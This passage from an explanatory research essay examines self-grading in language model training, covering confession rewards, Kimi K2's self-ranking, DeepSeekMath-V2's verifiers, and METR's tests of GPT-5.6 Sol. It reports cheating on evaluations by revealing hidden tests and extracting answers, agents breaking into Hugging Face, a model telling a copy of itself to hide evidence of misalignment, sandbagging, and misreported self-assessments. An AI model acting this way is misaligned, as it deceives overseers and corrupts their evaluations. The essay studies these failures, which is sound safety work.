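where H is the policy's entropy, the spread of its answers. The first term pulls the policy towards the verifier, and the second pays it for giving less varied answers. The policy that maximises the sum always writes the one answer that the verifier considers most likely.

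Gorbett and Shirazi acknowledge that a policy could drift towards the verifier's style or collapse onto its preferred answers. They saw neither, but they trained small models (0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters) for a single pass over 5,000 prompts. They cite a KL penalty as protection against drift, although they set its coefficient to zero in their experiments.

Two frontier models compared the trained models' answers with those of the untrained models on 805 prompts and preferred the trained models' answers in 52.5% to 71.4% of cases, counting ties as half. In controls with Qwen2.5-0.5B, the trained model won 70.0% of comparisons when trained with the best outside verifier, 63.0% when it served as its own verifier, and 55.8% when the verifier had random weights. A separate model therefore helps, but self-grading achieved about two thirds of the outside verifier's improvement over an even split,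 and the random verifier achieved more than a quarter.

Some of the published answers also became less accurate after training. An instruction-tuned Qwen model had correctly named Canberra as the capital of Australia. After training, it gave the same answer but falsely added that Canberra is the country's largest city, lies on the northern coast and has more than three million people. A verifier with no reference answer may rate these claims as likely because they resemble ordinary descriptions of capitals.

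### Confessions

A developer can also reward a model for reporting its own shortcuts. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method in which the model answers as usual and is then asked for a second output, called a confession. In the confession, the model lists the instructions that its answer should have followed, says whether the answer followed each one, and notes any uncertainties.

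A separate reward model scores the model's confession only for honesty and completeness, and this score never affects the reward for the main answer. If the model cheats and admits it, it keeps the reward for cheating and gets another for the admission. Unlike a model whose stated grade is its reward, it can't set its own score, because the separate reward model judges whether the confession is accurate.

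Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, explain why honesty should be the easiest way for a model to score well on a confession, a report on its own answer. Suppose a coding problem is so hard that an honest solution passes 10% of the time, while a trick fools the grader half the time. The trick then scores higher on average. Even if a false confession also fools its judge half the time, an honest one scores higher as long as the judge accepts it more than half the time. An honest confession should easily meet that threshold, because the model can point to the trick it used, and checking one admitted fault takes less work than searching an answer for all possible faults.

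OpenAI trained a model using a weak judge to score both its answers and its confessions, in which it reported its own failures. The task required sentences with exact numbers of words, which the judge was bad at counting. The model learned to write "(12)" after a sentence that didn't have 12 words. The judge's accuracy on the answers fell, but the confessions became more accurate, and the model eventually admitted nearly all its failures. This is good evidence that an exploitable judge can still reward honest reports. However, the task is unusually well suited to confessions, because a wrong word count is easy to verify once someone points it out.

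In broader tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, a version of GPT-5 Thinking broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. This appears to be a share of all cases, so it doesn't measure the share of violations that the model failed to confess. If the model broke instructions in 20% of cases, for example, it would have failed to confess to about 22% of its violations.

A later comparison by Barak and colleagues found that training made the model more likely to state clearly that it had failed an objective. Training had little effect when the model had behaved well, so there was no sign that it had learned to confess to everything. Confessions seemed to get worse on a test of sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below one's ability. The model often admitted giving wrong answers without saying it did so to avoid a consequence of scoring well.

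When another model tried to detect what had influenced an answer, it also did worse in many cases with the confession than with the model's written reasoning. Barak and colleagues note that these tests didn't suit confessions well, since many concerned the influence of a hint rather than wrongdoing. They also warn that a model may answer the questions in the confession report honestly without revealing a problem that nobody thought to ask about.

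Confessions reveal misbehaviour but don't prevent it, and OpenAI calls the work a small-scale proof of concept. The argument that confessions will be honest also depends on it being harder to get a false report accepted than a true one. If a model can predict which claims its judge won't check, "I followed every instruction" may be the easiest report to write, and checking that claim can be as hard as grading the original answer.

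Most missed confessions came from genuine confusion, which is the most important limit on using confessions in self-grading. A model that has replaced its tests or invented a policy to satisfy a judge may have something to confess, but one that has added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 probably believes its answer is right, so an honest confession would repeat the mistake.

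## Do the small-model results hold for large models?

There is strong public evidence that large models exploit graders, but it is much less clear whether they do so when they grade themselves. The developers of two large systems have described how their models judged their own work during training. However, the published results mostly show how good the finished models were, not whether grades rose faster than quality during training.

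### Large models and outside graders

METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and couldn't settle on a score because the model cheated so often (METR, 2026). METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model completes tasks of that length half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, the test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol depends on how METR treats the attempts in which it caught the model cheating.

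| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | – |

METR considers none of these figures robust. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed the hidden tests. In another, the model extracted source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in this model than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, though it notes that prompt wording can affect the rate. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but this is little reason to doubt the finding, because it is unflattering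 to OpenAI. Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*, reports that OpenAI's own system card also acknowledges cheating.

In August 2026, METR reported that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation seemed to focus mainly on how the evaluation's scorer worked.

So the tendency to exploit graders doesn't disappear with scale. But these models got around a program that checked their work, much as Qwen3-4B did when it replaced its own tests, rather than getting a copy of themselves to accept a wrong answer as right. A model prone to one of these behaviors might not be prone to the other.

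OpenAI's published training guidelines address part of the problem. The company said in September 2026 that automated graders should not see a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before its answer, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. If a grader marked down reasoning that mentions cheating, the model could score better by cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model that states its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that doesn't. OpenAI has disclosed that graders accidentally scored the chain of thought in some training of recent models, a disclosure discussed in Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*.

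Hiding the chain of thought would not have stopped the inflation in Zhou's self-play, where the persuasive text was part of the answer itself.

### Kimi K2 ranks its own answers

Kimi K2 is a model with about a trillion parameters from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Where possible, Moonshot trained it with automatic checks such as answer keys and unit tests. For creative writing and open-ended questions, the model judged its own answers. According to the *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), it wrote several answers to a prompt, then compared them in pairs against a set of rubrics. The resulting ranking provided the reward.

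A critic that has to rank answers can't give them all the top grade, so the model gains nothing if the critic becomes more lenient overall. The model can still gain by writing whatever the critic prefers in a comparison, and two of the rubrics try to block easy ways of doing this. One forbids opening with a compliment to the user or the question. The other forbids any sentence that explains why the answer is good or how it met the request. Such sentences are close to the self-praise that did the most harm in the CHERRL experiments. However, the critic itself enforces these rubrics, and it can weigh them against its own preferences unless the developers make them mandatory.

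The developers also tried to keep the critic from drifting by updating it throughout training on the model's latest answers to tasks with checkable results. They hoped that better judgement on those tasks would carry over to essays and advice. They added two further measures against exploits that appeared in small models. They reduce the reward for answers over a length budget, and on instruction-following tasks, they separately check for answers that falsely claim to have followed an instruction.

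The rubrics introduced their own bias towards confident answers. They penalise hedges such as "I might be wrong" along with self-praise, and they favour a single clear answer when the user asks for a recommendation. The technical report acknowledges that K2 may therefore overstate its certainty. A confident tone is easy for the model to produce, so discouraging self-praise in this way may have made sounding certain a more effective way to raise its score.

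K2 won 85.0% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-Auto v2.0. This is weak evidence that the training avoided reward hacking, because the small model that learned to invent content policies scored even higher on the same test. K2 also ranked fifth on a public leaderboard in July 2025, based on over 3,000 blind votes by users. This is better evidence, but people can also be swayed by confidence, and neither result compares K2 with a version trained without self-critique. The self-critique may have helped, had no effect, or reduced quality in a way that other training made up for.

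### DeepSeekMath-V2 checks its own proofs

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, because human experts marked some of the final work. DeepSeek's model writes mathematical proofs in ordinary language. An answer key is of little use for grading them, since a proof can reach the right conclusion through faulty steps.

They began with a verifier, a model that reads a proof without a reference solution, lists its flaws and gives it a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Experts had scored a sample of proofs, and the verifier earned

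1 − |its score − expert's score|

as long as it used the right format. This reward has an obvious loophole. If a proof deserves 0, the verifier gets full marks for a 0 even if every flaw it lists is invented.

The researchers therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to check whether the listed flaws exist and justify the score. Experts also supplied the training labels for this model. The researchers then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's rating, so an invented flaw lowered the reward even when the score was right. On held-out proofs, the average rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's scores remained as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier's ratings were used in both the reward and this measurement, so the rise could mean that the verifier invented fewer flaws, or only that it learned to write analyses that the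 meta-verifier rates highly.

Shao and colleagues then trained the prover to write proofs that the verifier scores highly. When they asked it to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier could easily find errors. This happened before they rewarded the prover for assessing itself, so a large model can be overconfident about its own work without any reward for inflating the grade.

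They then made honest self-assessment part of the reward:

reward = 0.76 × verifier's score + 0.24 × (1 − |own score − verifier's score|) × meta-verifier's rating

The table shows what the prover earns when its response has the right format and the meta-verifier gives its self-assessment full marks.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Prover's own score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
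| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Unlike the models in the Selfgrade experiment, the prover isn't rewarded simply for giving itself a high grade. It receives a higher reward for admitting that a proof failed than for claiming the proof is correct, and the highest reward for writing a proof that passes. But the scheme measures honesty by agreement with the verifier. If the verifier misses a flaw that the prover has detected, the prover receives 1.00 for not reporting the flaw and only 0.76 for giving itself a 0. How well the scheme works therefore depends on how often the verifier misses flaws.

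Shao and colleagues expected this to become harder as the prover improved, since better proofs have subtler errors. So they ran the verifier many times on each new proof and had the meta-verifier check the flaws it reported. Each proof received the lowest score that enough confirmed analyses supported, and it counted as correct if no analysis found a real flaw. They then trained the verifier on these scores. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced all human labelling, and they report that its labels agreed well with expert judgement.

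Repeated readings help catch flaws that the verifier sometimes detects. If each reading independently has a 10% chance of catching a flaw, the chance that 64 readings all miss it is 0.9⁶⁴, or about 0.1%. But if the verifier never detects a flaw, 64 readings are no better than one, and the automatic labels would train the next verifier to treat the flawed proof as correct.

The expert marking suggests that this didn't happen on a large scale. In the most intensive search, the model kept rewriting its proofs until one passed all 64 checks or it had gone through 16 rounds. Experts then marked the highest-scoring proofs. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. On problems it didn't fully solve, it could usually identify the real faults in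 its own proofs.

This is the strongest evidence here that a large model can learn from a grader much like itself. The prover started each round as a copy of the verifier. The result isn't evidence that self-grading works without outside help, because the first verifier and meta-verifier both learned from expert labels. The marked proofs were also the ones that had survived the most checking, so we can't tell from them how many wrong proofs the verifier accepted during training.

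Some of the other published results are less informative. DeepSeekMath-V2 beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the researchers' own set of 91 problems, but its own verifier did the grading, and the other two models had not been trained to score well with that verifier.

### Does scale make self-grading safer?

On a fixed task, the gap between the judge's score and the true accuracy probably shrinks as models get stronger. A stronger model makes fewer mistakes, and the gap can't exceed the share of answers that are wrong.

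But developers rarely keep training a model on tasks it has mastered, because it no longer learns anything from them. K2's developers measured how often an earlier version of the model solved each mathematics and logic problem, and kept only the moderately difficult ones for training. These problems had answer keys, but the same reasoning applies to self-graded work. If developers always choose tasks that the model gets right about half the time, the grade can overstate accuracy by up to 50 percentage points, however capable the model is.

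A larger model should also be a better judge. But by the rule derived earlier, at 50% accuracy the judge's discrimination has to exceed 0.5 before a gain in accuracy raises the reward more than an equal gain in persuasion. With self-grading, the judge and the policy improve together, so the outcome depends on whether the judge gets better at spotting errors faster than the policy gets better at making them convincing.

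Of the four model sizes Zhou tested, the three larger ones had less room to inflate their grades than the smallest, but they used a larger share of it (87% to 93%, compared with 76%). This is weak evidence about large models, because even the largest one tested had only 14 billion parameters and the pattern may not continue.

Stronger models may also write more persuasive errors, but the evidence is indirect. Shao and colleagues found that better provers wrote proofs whose faults the verifier could miss on a single reading. OpenAI has found that models become harder to monitor as they grow more capable, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report. Monitoring for misbehaviour differs from marking answers, but both require a model to notice what another model has got wrong or left out. Adding more frontier judges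 may not help much, since their errors overlap.

Large training runs also draw more answers than the small experiments did, which gives a rare shortcut more chances to appear.

A fall in detected cheating wouldn't show whether the small-model results hold for large models. METR warns that if future models show much less bad behaviour, they may have learned to avoid detection. METR has already seen GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to instruct another copy of itself to hide evidence of misalignment.

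Outside researchers with access to training itself may provide more evidence. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to let four organisations examine its models and internal systems. One of them, METR, will focus on the company's largest reinforcement-learning run. Another, Apollo Research, plans a report on training incentives to assess whether training encouraged models to work covertly against their developers, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The four claims Apollo has said it will assess don't include self-grading, though it would be natural to examine alongside that question.

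### Self-rated reports

In public reports, companies also use their models to rate those models' work. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research its model Claude performs. The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. At the second-highest level, Claude "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

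Claude also did much of the measuring. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from internal records. Claude investigated how people and AI had carried them out, and a separate Claude grader rated the level of automation.

This is self-grading, but Anthropic presents the ratings as a measurement for the public, whereas the training experiments used grades as a reward. If the ratings aren't used in training or selection, Claude can't learn from them what impresses the grader, and the grader's errors don't grow through optimisation. That would change if Anthropic chose between versions of Claude by their ratings, because selection can inflate a score without any training.

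A grader can be wrong even when nobody is trying to exploit it. More than 90% of the work was at the "leads" level or the one below it, where AI collaborates closely with people. If the two levels cover 90% of the work, and the grader wrongly moved 10% of the collaborative tasks up to "leads" but made no other mistakes, Claude would have led about 19% of the work, not the measured 26%. A constant error of this kind couldn't explain most of the rise since February, but a change in the grader or in the records could.

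Asking people instead doesn't guarantee a better figure. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied partly on a survey about model use, and judged the survey weak evidence because of its sample size, its framing, and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers to such questions.

Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor the index. If they rated 200 randomly chosen tasks by hand, their estimate of a 26% share would have a standard error of about three points. That is probably precise enough to reveal an error as large as the seven points in the example.
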